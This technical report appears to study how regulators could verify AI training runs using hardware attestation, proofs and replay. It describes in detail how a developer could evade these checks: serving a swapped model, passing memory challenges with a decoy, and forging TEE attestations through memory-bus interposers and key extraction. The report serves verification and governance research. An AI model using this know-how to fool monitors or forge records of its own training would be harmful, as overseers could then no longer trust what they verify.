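Nobody could have started this run before the seed $r$ existed, and the run must have finished by the time the verifier received the last commitment. The developer has to commit to the data before seeing $r$, because otherwise they could choose data to suit it. The method works with attestation, proofs and replay. If the run continues from an older model, the method dates only the new part of the training.

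The dates of a training run also allow a rough check on where it took place. In 30 days, 1,000 GPUs at $10^{15}$ operations per second each can perform at most $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If a developer completed a run of $10^{25}$ operations in that time and claims to have used only those GPUs, it must have used other machines as well.

A proof contains no information about where the computation happened. Attestation is more useful here because each report can be traced to a particular chip. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. A verifier could compare these certificates with its inventory and then visit the building. But a developer that has extracted a chip's signing key can sign reports anywhere. A network tap or power meter at the declared site provides evidence that doesn't depend on the key, since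 a large training run produces a recognisable pattern of traffic and power use. If reports keep arriving but the site doesn't show that pattern, the run is happening somewhere else.

### A model swapped after the check

The developer could pass every check on a model's training and then serve a different model to the public. Each server can attest to the hash of the weights it loads, but Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme could give two quite different models the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function. The attestation also has to cover the server's settings. She reports that Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited WhatsApp's confidential AI design and stressed the danger of leaving out feature flags and environment variables.

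She also suggests memory-residency challenges, in which the verifier demands a quick calculation using the approved weights. A GPU that doesn't already hold them in its fast memory will answer too late. This would catch a simple model swap, but an operator with spare GPU memory could keep the approved model loaded for the challenges and serve customers with a smaller one.

The verifier therefore also has to test real answers. In one design that Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, an auditor selects a random sample, and the developer has to show by recomputation that the declared model produced the sampled traffic. If another model handles 1% of requests, checking 500 random requests gives a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that it handled. The audit would miss requests that bypass the gateway, so the verifier needs to know about every cable that leaves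 the building.

### Adversary against method

The table covers a declared run, assuming the verifier has dealt with the other lies separately. "Combination" means attestation of the whole run plus replay or proofs of random segments.

| Setting | Attestation | Proof of training | Replay | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and cloud provider | Usually enough, because the provider has little to gain from attacking its own chips | Sound, but more work than the risk justifies | Works well, because the customer already has the data | Worth having for an expensive run, since a few replayed segments cost little |
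| Buyer and anonymous seller | Weak, because the seller has the machine and no reputation | Sound, if the job is small enough to prove | Works well if the buyer withholds payment until the check passes | Replay does most of the work, and attestation cannot be relied on for secrecy |
| Regulator and developer | Catches careless or cheap cheating, but not a developer willing to attack its servers | Withstands the developer's control of the chips | Catches widespread cheating, if the developer will load its secrets into a trusted cluster | The best practical choice, because the developer must forge signatures and also survive random checks |
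| State and rival state | Inadequate alone, because the rival can attack chips at leisure | Strong, if both sides have examined the equations and any setup | Depends on a cluster that both sides trust, and on transcripts that are hard to fake | Necessary, with inspections and a search for hidden sites |

Some facts about a real case would change these verdicts. For example, if a developer rents its chips from a cloud company that would refuse to help it cheat, attestation becomes nearly as useful to the regulator as to an ordinary customer. Attestation loses that advantage if the cloud company owns a large stake in the developer.

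Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. If opening a server leaves marks and inspectors can arrive without notice, a developer or state that attacks even one machine runs a real risk of being caught. The marks are of little use if the owner can replace the damaged server before anyone sees it.

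Whether replay is adequate also depends on what the verifier is worried about. Random checks suit a regulator who wants to know whether a developer used ten times the declared compute. A rival state worried about a backdoor that takes only a few altered steps would need a proof or replay of the entire run.

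## Whether attestation holds when the machine's owner attacks it

A developer that owns its servers can open them, run any software on them and take as long as it likes. Researchers working under the same conditions have forged attestations on genuine machines, including some with every security update installed. Some of their attacks needed only software, while others needed a soldering iron and less than $1,000 of equipment.

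### Leaks inside the processor

The early forgeries targeted SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program (an enclave), whereas TDX protects a whole virtual machine. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether they are permitted, and discards the results if they aren't. The discarded work leaves traces inside the chip. In 2018, Foreshadow used such traces to read the contents of enclaves, including the key that signs SGX attestations. In 2020, SGAxe obtained attestation keys through a different leak, on machines that already had Intel's fixes for Foreshadow.

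Both attacks required running software on the machine, but no special equipment. With a stolen key, an attacker could sign a report that any program was running in an enclave, and a verifier would have accepted the report even if the program was running on an unprotected computer.

Intel responded by releasing new microcode, the low-level processor software it can update after sale, and issuing new attestation keys for updated machines. A verifier could then refuse machines that lacked the update. Intel has no such fix for the attacks that followed in autumn 2025.

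### Same data, same address, same ciphertext

A server keeps most of its working data on memory modules, which plug into slots outside the processor. A CPU with a TEE encrypts protected data before sending it to these modules. The 2025 attacks all used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can record or alter the traffic. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on its successor, DDR5.

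None of the three broke the cipher, AES. They exploited the way Intel and AMD use it on servers, which amounts to

$$c = E_K(a, m)$$

where $K$ is a secret key, $a$ the memory address, $m$ the data and $c$ the ciphertext. The formula contains nothing that changes over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes the secret digits 7, 3, 3, 7 to one address in turn. An observer might see P2, K9, K9, P2. That already reveals which digits are equal, and if the observer ever sees the program write a known 7 there, it learns that P2 means 7. By collecting such pairs it can build a dictionary from ciphertext back to data, without ever learning $K$.

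The version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. It included a counter $v$ that changed with every write:

$$c = E_K(a, v, m)$$

It also checked that nobody had altered the data (integrity protection) or put back an old copy (replay protection). But it covered little memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the change to deterministic encryption as a way to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

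The older protection is hard to extend to a terabyte of memory. A terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, the usual unit of transfer between processor and memory. An 8-byte counter for each block would take up an eighth of the memory. The counters would not fit on the chip, so the processor would have to store them outside and protect them with a tree of hashes. If each node of the tree covers eight below it, the tree has 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte, and any read may require checks at several levels. Caching would avoid many of these checks, but the rest would still slow the machine.

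### Three attacks on memory

Battering RAM is an active attack. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor treats as harmless. BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, did this with memory modules that misreported their size. Intel and AMD responded with checks at startup. The new interposer defeats those checks by behaving normally during startup and creating the duplicate addresses afterwards.

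The hardware cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work. The attacker needs only brief access to the machine. The researchers told SecurityWeek that a rogue technician, a police force or someone handling memory modules during shipping could get that access.

On Intel machines, the attack let an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory. The attacker could therefore steal an attestation key, or change a program after the processor had measured it, in which case a genuine report would mislead the verifier. On AMD machines, the attack broke SEV's attestation feature, so a verifier could have accepted a virtual machine with a backdoor as the approved one.

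WireTap observes traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack extracted an SGX attestation key using an interposer built from less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. As with Foreshadow, a verifier would have accepted false reports, but WireTap required the attacker to open the server.

TEE.fail extended this method to DDR5 and to TDX, which protects the virtual machines used with confidential GPUs. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail setup for under $1,000, using an outdated signal recorder and parts from second-hand marketplaces. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000 in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, where they inferred what an enclave was doing from the addresses that the processor requested. The attacker also has to control the operating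 system, which a machine's owner already does.

Their target was the key with which each Intel processor certifies its own quoting enclave. A single signature was enough to reveal it, because of the algebra of the signature scheme, ECDSA. To sign a message with hash $z$, the program picks a secret one-time number $k$, derives a public value $r$ from it, and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(z + r\,d) \bmod n$$

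where $d$ is the private key and $n$ a public constant. The signature consists of $r$ and $s$. Anyone who also learns $k$ can solve for the key:

$$d = (s\,k - z)\,r^{-1} \bmod n$$

The signing program processes $k$ a few digits at a time, and deterministic encryption gives each possible value of those digits a recognisable ciphertext. The researchers matched the ciphertexts, read off $k$ and calculated $d$.

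The machine had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate", at the time. A verifier who did everything right, including checking for missing updates, would have accepted reports about virtual machines that did not exist. Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 server processors as affected.

The result against AMD was narrower. AMD chips sign attestations in a separate small processor, and TEE.fail did not extract the key used there. It did extract a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding switched on. That feature stops software on the host from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the same data from the wires. A training program that signs its checkpoints with its own key would be vulnerable to the same attack. EnclaveX, which gives each approved machine a signing key, would also be vulnerable,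 although it is meant to withstand physical probing of memory.

The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because an attestation report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one.

### From a stolen CPU key to a false GPU report

The GPU's report does not cover the training program, so the verifier relies on the CPU's quote for that. Once the owner can forge the quote, the GPU's report loses most of its value as evidence.

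Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with NVIDIA's confidential mode. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, then ran two applications without any TEE protection: a service for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

A developer could falsify a training record in the same way. It would write a quote that names the approved training image and fill the report field with any hashes it liked for the data, settings, starting weights and finished model. It would also need a GPU report that answers the verifier's fresh nonce, which any genuine GPU in confidential mode can supply. The developer could have trained the model with other data on other chips, or copied the weights from elsewhere. A challenge at the start of the run would not help, because the holder of the key can sign an answer to any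 challenge.

The verifier could make the lie harder by demanding reports from as many different GPUs as the run supposedly used. The developer would then need that many genuine GPUs, though it could still use them for something else. The verifier could also demand an attestation quote from every server. A run on 100,000 GPUs with eight to a server has 12,500 servers, and the developer would have to steal a key from each. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news article that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. At that speed, 12,500 servers would take 625 hours. The real total would be higher because somebody has to take each server out of service and put it back, but a large company or a state could manage it. The number of employees who would know might be a greater obstacle than the work itself.

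### What the attacks left intact

None of these attacks extracted a GPU's attestation key. A genuine chip had signed the borrowed NVIDIA report. An H100 keeps its memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. Neither fact helps while the CPU controls what the GPU computes, but both would matter for a chip that could attest to its own task, as Graphcore's experimental IPU design does.

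The makers' root keys are also safe. Intel's certificate ties each stolen key to one processor's identifier, so a thief who extracts a key from a machine at home cannot use it to sign reports as a machine in Google's data centre. This limits the damage considerably for a cloud customer but much less for a regulator, because the developer has physical access to the machines whose reports the regulator wants.

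### An attack on AMD that needs no interposer

In May 2026, AMD's attestation failed at a more basic level on one generation of processors, EPYC Milan. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which a Milan processor derives its attestation keys.

AMD had designed those keys to survive flaws in old firmware. The processor starts from a root secret $S_{255}$ and hashes it repeatedly:

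$$S_{i-1} = H(S_i)$$

Firmware with security version 10 receives $S_{10}$. It can hash $S_{10}$ to get $S_9$, but it cannot reverse the hash to get $S_{11}$. An attacker who takes over version 10 can therefore forge reports only for version 10 and earlier, so a verifier who requires version 11 should be safe.

Anyone with $S_{255}$ can calculate the keys for every version. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021, without technical details, to run their own code on the small processor that handles AMD's attestation. The chip blocked attempts to read the root secret but did not properly protect its storage location against writing, which let them recover the secret. The attacker needs control of the host and the ability to reinstall old firmware. A verifier would have accepted a report that the latest firmware was protecting a virtual machine when neither the firmware nor the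 protection was there.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it believed no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. That is a weak answer, because the versioned keys are meant to prevent an old flaw from compromising reports about new firmware, and they failed to do so here. Updating the firmware doesn't help, since the owner can reinstall the old version, extract the secret and then forge reports about the update.

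Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A verifier can refuse reports from Milan chips and accept those from newer ones. Other recent software attacks on AMD's protection, such as RMPocalypse in 2025 and StackWarp in 2026, are easier to deal with, because AMD issued updates and a verifier can tell from a report whether a machine has them.

### Is a physical attack a fair test?

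AMD and Intel both say their security guarantees don't cover interposers. Intel did not assign a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw, to WireTap or Battering RAM, and pointed to a 2021 publication that stated the limits of its memory encryption. Schneier, a cryptographer, concedes that the attacks require physical access but writes, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

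The companies are right about their technical documents, but Schneier has a point about the purpose of the product, since customers use an enclave so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. A verifier of training runs has to allow for any attack the developer can carry out, regardless of what the documents say.

### New memory encryption

The most direct repair is to restore replay protection and ciphertext that changes with every write. An owner cannot undo this repair by opening the case, so it would hold even if the owner were helping the attacker. But Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that microcode cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026), a paper from the Japanese company Acompany, calls it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

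Intel offers a partial fix on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, a mode that stores a check value with the data. Intel says the check value is 29 bits long, so altered data would pass by chance about once in 537 million attempts. Intel recommends this mode against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. It does not stop attacks that only read data, such as TEE.fail, because they alter nothing that the check could detect.

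Software can hide repeated values in the meantime. An article quoted in a comment on Schneier's post describes one such method from the researchers, which places a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data before encryption. This doubles the memory needed, so it would be expensive for a whole training program.

For evidence about training, though, it might be enough to protect the keys that sign quotes and the session keys between CPU and GPU in this way. Hardening the programs that handle these keys would stop a listening device from stealing them, but would not stop an active device from changing the training program.

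### Seals and guarded sites

A sealed enclosure could show that somebody had opened the server. Banks go further and keep their keys in small devices that erase the keys when opened. Training servers are harder to protect because they are large and hot, and technicians regularly replace broken parts.

An inspector would have to seal the server first and then have it generate new keys, because an owner who had already extracted the old key could keep using it to forge reports. Sakurai mentions a factory reset in SGX that an organisation could use to clear old secrets when it installs a machine. Under an agreement between rivals, the inspector would have to watch the reset and keep the machine sealed from then on.

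Chip makers assume that guards, cameras and locked cages protect the machine, but an owner who attacks it controls all three. The verifier would have to station its own people at the site, or at least control the cameras and locks. That would be a large intrusion for a company, and a larger one for a state.

### Proof of location

Several projects try to show where a machine is, assuming that an interposer is unlikely inside a reputable data centre. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) link the CPU's report to one from a TPM, a separate security chip with a certificate from the cloud provider. This prevents an attacker from combining a report from a machine at home with a certificate from a machine in the cloud. They tested it on Google Cloud.

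Sakurai's design leaves out the TPM. The organisation that owns a processor signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation matches. This adds about five milliseconds to a check. An attacker who has stolen a key from another machine still fails the check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. Intel is developing a similar scheme for its own processors. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, the owner signs a statement that a particular platform belongs to it.

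These designs depend on trusting the organisation that controls the machine. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data centre as a disinterested third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If a developer trains in its own building, the organisation under suspicion also signs the certificate, so the certificate is no stronger evidence than the developer's own claim.

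The method would be more useful with a different signatory. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Adding a processor requires a majority vote and physical checks, which a member sometimes witnesses in person. An inspectorate could keep the same kind of register for AI chips and use it to identify reports from chips that the developer never declared. The register would not reveal that the developer had stolen a declared machine's key, so seals or inspectors would also have to keep the developer out of the declared machines.

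### Revoking stolen keys

A chip maker can declare a stolen key invalid so that verifiers reject its signatures, but someone has to report the theft first. A cloud company that finds an interposer in a customer's rack has every reason to report it, but an owner who installed the interposer will not.

A careful verifier might still detect some stolen keys, for example when one processor appears to sign reports about two jobs it could not have run at the same time. A developer could avoid this kind of detection by using each stolen key only for the machine it came from and keeping the timing of the reports plausible.

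Revoking every vulnerable key would not solve the problem either. Chuang and colleagues say their attack affects nearly all server TEEs on commercially available hardware, so a verifier that rejected all of those would have almost none left to accept. New keys were safe after Foreshadow because the update had closed the leak, but on today's memory an owner can steal a new key the same way as the old one.

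### What would show that the weakness is repaired

The first sign that attestation can hold against a machine's owner would be a new processor with better memory encryption. An independent laboratory could test it directly by writing the same value to the same address many times and checking, on the wires between processor and memory, that the ciphertext differs each time. The laboratory would then put back an old ciphertext and check that the processor rejects it. The processor should pass both tests across its entire protected memory and with the settings that large training runs use, because the protection would not help if developers switched it off to speed up training.

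Passing these tests would rule out attacks through memory, but an owner could attack in other ways. In 2021 researchers used timed voltage changes to run their own firmware on AMD's security processor and extract attestation secrets from three generations of chips. The laboratory therefore also needs permission to attack the processor itself, with the tools and time that a state would have, and freedom to publish what it finds. It would be a good sign if the makers treated a successful interposer attack as a flaw they had to fix.

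The link to the GPU needs a separate test, in which the laboratory would present a report from a GPU in another building, as the TEE.fail researchers did. The verifier's software should reject it. If that rejection depends on the CPU reporting correctly, the test has to include a CPU whose key the laboratory already holds. A GPU that could measure the training program itself and sign the result would pass even with that CPU.

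## How deployed systems that relied on trusted hardware have fared

Companies have relied on trusted hardware to protect secrets for years, sometimes on machines that strangers own. Researchers have broken several of these systems, but none of the operators has announced that criminals have done so.

### One secret for a whole network

Secret Network is a blockchain (a shared public ledger) whose programs can handle balances and messages without revealing them. It has run these programs in SGX enclaves since September 2020. According to *SoK*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, its weakness was that every machine on the network held the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, which unlocked all the private data. A new machine received the seed as soon as it passed attestation.

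In August 2022 a flaw became public that let software read enclave secrets on some Intel chips. Intel planned to keep accepting unpatched machines until March 2023. Van Schaik and colleagues bought an ordinary server with a vulnerable chip, joined the Secret Network blockchain and extracted the seed from which its decryption keys were derived. Machines that proposed new blocks had to deposit about $35,100, but an ordinary member needed only a valid attestation. The researchers decrypted one of their own transactions and a private image they had created. They could have used the same seed to decrypt every confidential balance and transfer on the network since 2020.

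According to Secret Network (2022), the researchers reported the problem on 3 October, 55 days after the flaw became public. The next day the developers blocked new machines from joining, and on 2 November they removed the vulnerable ones with an upgrade. About 20 vulnerable machines had joined since August, including the researchers' own. The developers traced nearly all the others to known participants and said they were confident that no data had leaked.

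Van Schaik and colleagues disagree, and write that users should assume that no earlier transaction is still private. This is the safer assumption, because copying the seed leaves no trace on the ledger, and knowing who owns a machine doesn't show what the owner did with it. The network moved to a new seed, but this protects only new data, because anyone can keep a copy of the old ledger. No money was at risk, since the network used SGX only for privacy and determined ownership by other means.

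After the 2022 break, Secret Network restricted new members to server-class hardware, which it considered less exposed. WireTap broke that hardware in 2025. Its researchers forged an attestation, joined the test network and accessed confidential data there. Secret Network had already stopped accepting new machines, drawn up a list of trusted ones and replaced the seed as a precaution. But all the machines still shared one master key, and Chuang and colleagues showed with their DDR5 interposer that they could obtain it without forging an attestation, by taking a private key directly from one machine's enclave.

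In 2025 the WireTap researchers also forged reports against Phala, a rival of Secret Network, and extracted keys that decrypted program data across Phala's network, SecurityWeek reported. Phala had said in 2022 that what happened to Secret Network would not happen to it. It blamed Secret Network's shared key, which made that network only as secure as its weakest machine.

### Films on the viewer's own computer

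With protected video, as with a claim about training, the owner of the machine is the one who might cheat. Film studios want viewers to be able to watch a disc but not copy it. According to *Full AACSess*, a 2023 CCC talk, the licensing body for ordinary Blu-ray quickly revoked leaked keys, but people kept extracting new ones from software updates and games consoles. The licensing body therefore required SGX for playing Ultra HD discs on PCs. The only licensed PC player was CyberLink's PowerDVD, whose server sent the disc keys to an enclave after checking its attestation.

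Van Schaik and colleagues found that the server also accepted machines whose attestation showed a known, unpatched flaw. They used the Foreshadow attack to steal the attestation key from one such machine. They then ran CyberLink's key-download program outside SGX and used the stolen key to sign a false report that it was running inside. The server sent them genuine keys, which they used to play an unmodified disc with a free video player on a computer without SGX.

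When the researchers published their findings in 2022, CyberLink's server was still accepting machines with Foreshadow, a flaw that had been public since 2018. CyberLink had a commercial reason to accept them, because refusing every outdated machine would have locked out paying customers. The repair came in a BIOS update, which PC owners usually have to install themselves, and the typical PC or motherboard maker took 52 days to offer one for half its affected products. A regulator would face a similar choice if a serious flaw became public halfway through a six-month training run. It could reject the developer's reports until the developer had stopped and patched every server, or accept reports that it knew the developer could forge.

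The researchers suggested giving small groups of customers different keys, so that the licensing body could trace a pirated film to one group and revoke its key. Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop chips starting with the 11th Core generation, and its support page confirms that PCs with those chips cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs.

### Blockchain services in 2025

Crust pays people to store files on their computers and relies on SGX to show that they are storing the files. WireTap showed that this evidence can be forged with a stolen key. This is the blockchain case most similar to a false training record, because the computer's owner claims payment for work the computer never did.

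BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Whoever does this sees other people's trades before they take effect and could profit by placing their own first, which is called front-running. BuilderNet runs the software in TDX, and according to its documentation, people who send it transactions can use attestation to verify that operators run the correct program. Chuang and colleagues reported that BuilderNet processes millions of dollars in value each month, and showed that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and front-run without detection.

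Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, answered that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy. The live service accepts only approved operators in vetted cloud data centres, and it checks their network addresses as well as their attestations. Flashbots therefore saw no need for changes. This is a good defence of the live service, but it relies on knowing who the operators are and where their machines are. Flashbots says it wants to open BuilderNet to more operators, and plans to require proof that their machines are in approved data centres.

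Intel revoked one genuine key that the TEE.fail researchers had used in a public bot to forge reports. It updated its revocation list on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public, which is fairly slow for a key whose theft had been announced. A verifier using an older copy of the list would still have accepted the forgeries. The researchers had told chip makers and affected operators about the underlying weakness between April and August, according to CyberInsider.

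Operators have become faster at fixing flaws that can be patched in software. When Intel disclosed four TDX problems in August 2026, Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) reported that two were in software Flashbots didn't use. Its affected systems already had the fixes for the other two. The machines running BuilderNet, which Flashbots considered unaffected, had not yet received the patch.

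### Signal's contact lists and recovery keys

The messaging app Signal identifies which of a user's contacts also use it by sending their phone numbers to an SGX enclave. The app checks the enclave's attestation first, so that Signal's staff can't collect address books. The program in the enclave also disguises which parts of memory it reads, because the host could otherwise work out which numbers it was looking up.

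*SGAxe*, the paper on the 2020 attack, examined what stolen attestation keys meant for Signal. A stolen key would undermine the app's check, but an outsider would also have to divert the phone's connection to a fake server, which would be much easier for Signal or its hosting company. Messages never pass through this enclave in readable form, so breaking it would expose address books but not conversations. No theft of this kind has become public.

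Signal also stores a recovery secret for people who lose their phones, and protects it with a PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so the enclave has to block further attempts after a few wrong guesses. An attacker who broke the enclave could try every PIN. In 2024 Signal's engineers described a system that splits the secret between Intel's SGX at Microsoft, AMD's SEV-SNP at Google and Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so that breaking one kind of enclave is not enough to recover the secret. By then they had rolled out part of the system to millions of users.

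The three technologies are less independent than they look. In 2025 the same kind of interposer worked against both Intel and AMD. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Nitro has no hardware memory encryption and doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Using three companies probably helps more than using three kinds of chip. But all three companies are American, so the US government could order them all to cooperate. The same article notes that in 2023 the government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand.

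### Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple runs it on servers with its own chips and adds several protections:

- Apple publishes a measurement of every production software build in a public log. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears there, and researchers can examine the builds.
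- Staff photograph the server's components in high resolution before sealing it, then check it again when it reaches the data centre. Apple says that an outside observer monitors this process.
- Requests pass through a relay that another company runs, which hides the user's network address. Someone who had broken into one server would find it hard to steer a chosen person's requests there.
- The servers keep no user data after answering, so a later break-in should find no old requests.

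WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in 2025, applies similar ideas to AI features such as message summaries. It uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, along with an outside relay and a public record of its software. In response to the interposer attacks, Meta said its additional protections would stop anyone from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that an attacker could extract secrets (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

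Neither service has reported a breach of its hardware protection. However, outsiders can't fit an interposer to a server in Apple's or Meta's buildings, so the lack of reported breaches is very little evidence that the chips would withstand one. Apple makes the chip, writes the software and owns the building. Its users get good evidence that a rogue employee would struggle to read their requests, but weaker evidence about what Apple could do if the whole company decided to cheat.

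### Possession, shared keys and location

| System | Who holds the machines | What one broken machine exposes | Main protection outside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Network in 2022 | Anyone who passes attestation | All private data since 2020 | None for privacy |
| PowerDVD | The viewer under suspicion | Keys that open discs | Revocation of leaked keys |
| BuilderNet | Approved operators in vetted clouds | Configuration secrets and a chance to front-run | Approved operators and network addresses |
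| Signal's split recovery secret | Three cloud companies | One share of the secret | Separate companies |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Requests that reach that server | Component checks, public log and relay |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Meta | Requests that reach that server | Public record of software and relay |

The researchers' attacks succeeded on machines in their own possession. The damage depended on how much one compromised machine could expose. It was greatest at Secret Network, where a single server exposed the whole network's history, and smallest in designs that limited what each machine could reveal.

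A data centre's physical security helps a verifier only if the verifier knows the machine is inside. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. But Google does not sign a statement that a particular TDX machine is in its building. It publishes the firmware, so somebody could run the same firmware at home and produce an attestation report that looks like one from Google. A third party who sees only the report therefore does not know where the machine is, though a customer who rents it directly from Google does.

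### From these systems to a training run

A developer that trains on its own servers is in the same position as the PowerDVD viewer, but has far more money and expertise. Signal, Apple and WhatsApp, by contrast, would lose customers if they cheated, so their good record is weak evidence that the developer's reports are honest. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* was written by someone who works at a company that builds on TEEs. When asked whether to trust a decentralised TEE network with a billion dollars, that person answered, "No, but I believe we can get there."

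Secret Network's failure is a less discouraging precedent for verifying training runs, because a stolen attestation key lets a developer lie about only one processor, whereas the seed stolen from Secret Network revealed every user's data.

Attackers could use the stolen seed on data that was already two years old. A developer that steals a key after training can also write a false record with old dates, but it can't change reports that the verifier has already received. The verifier should therefore collect signed reports throughout the run. Even these could be false if the attack was already possible when they were signed. The first servers that TEE.fail affects went on sale in 2023, more than two years before the paper was published, and someone else may have found the weakness earlier.

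Some of the surviving systems' protections would also work for training. A developer could record measurements of its training software in a public log, and inspectors could photograph the components of each server before sealing it. Apple organises the inspections of its own servers, but a regulator would need inspectors whom the developer doesn't employ.

### How much the lack of known forgeries proves

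The absence of known criminal forgeries is reassuring only if forgeries usually come to light. Suppose criminals had forged ten attestations, each with a 5% chance of discovery. The chance that nobody would have heard about any of them is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If the chance of discovery were 50%, it would be only 0.1%.

Failures are much easier to discover in some of these systems than in others. A customer who asks Crust for a missing file will notice that it is gone. Pirated Ultra HD films have circulated since 2017, but a copy doesn't show whether its maker broke SGX or found another way. Someone could decrypt Secret Network's transactions without telling anyone, and Blockworks reported the researchers' warning that it was impossible to know how many people had done so.

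A forged training record could go undetected for even longer, because the model would work normally and no customer would notice a missing file. People would discover the forgery only if an employee disclosed it, or if a check that didn't depend on the chip, such as replaying the training or measuring power use, gave results that didn't match the record.

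## What confidential training costs and how far it has scaled

The main drawback of training in confidential mode is lost speed. In measurements published in 2026, the same work took between 11% and 48% longer on a single server with eight GPUs, depending on the model and the software. Even a 48% slowdown is small compared with the overhead of proving a run, which the next section covers. Frontier runs use thousands of servers, however, and nobody appears to have published a figure for even two.

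### Where the time goes

The GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed, because data that stays inside its package doesn't need encrypting. The slowdown comes from encrypting commands and data that cross to another chip.

The CPU sends the GPU a separate command for each operation, and a training step can take hundreds or thousands of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that each command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode on a single B200, a Blackwell GPU. With eight GPUs in one confidential partition, each took about 31 microseconds. Developers can avoid much of this delay with a CUDA graph, which records a fixed sequence of commands and replays it with a single command. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model generating text, confidential mode made each step take 2.41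 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

Data travels between CPU and GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for devices in a server. The CPU encrypts the data in software, and only about one CPU core per GPU can do this at a time, which limits the speed to roughly 10 gigabytes per second. This limit hardly matters for text, because a batch of 4 million tokens, at 4 bytes each, is 16 megabytes and would cross in under two milliseconds.

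Traffic between GPUs is much heavier. Blackwell encrypts it on NVLink, and Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced the speed of direct copies by 11% to 18%. Small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. For collective operations, in which many GPUs combine or share values, they state a loss of 10%, but the speeds they report for summing (156 gigabytes per second with encryption and 185 without) amount to a loss of 16%.

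Confidential mode also prevents Blackwell GPUs from using their NVLink switches to add up gradients. The switches can normally do this as the gradients pass through, but in confidential mode they are outside the trusted part of the machine and can't read the data, so the GPUs have to do the adding (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*).

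### Training on one server

Asad and Grunseid ran each training job with confidential mode on and off, using the same server, disk and eight B200s. Between runs, they changed only the GPUs' confidential setting and whether the virtual machine ran under Intel's TDX. They restarted the server each time because earlier jobs can leave GPUs in a bad state. An early test without a restart showed a 16% penalty on a workload where the real penalty was 2%.

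Verma and Drean tested fine-tuning on eight H200s, from the older Hopper generation, and on eight B300s, a later Blackwell model. They report the slowdown as lost throughput, which the table converts to extra time. The same slowdown is a larger percentage when expressed as extra time. For example, a server that does 18% less work per hour needs 22% longer to finish.

| Model and method | GPUs | Extra time | Measured by |
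|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense model, bf16 | 8 B200 | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 41B dense model, FP8 | 8 B200 | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 43B mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200 | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | 48% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 42% | Verma and Drean |

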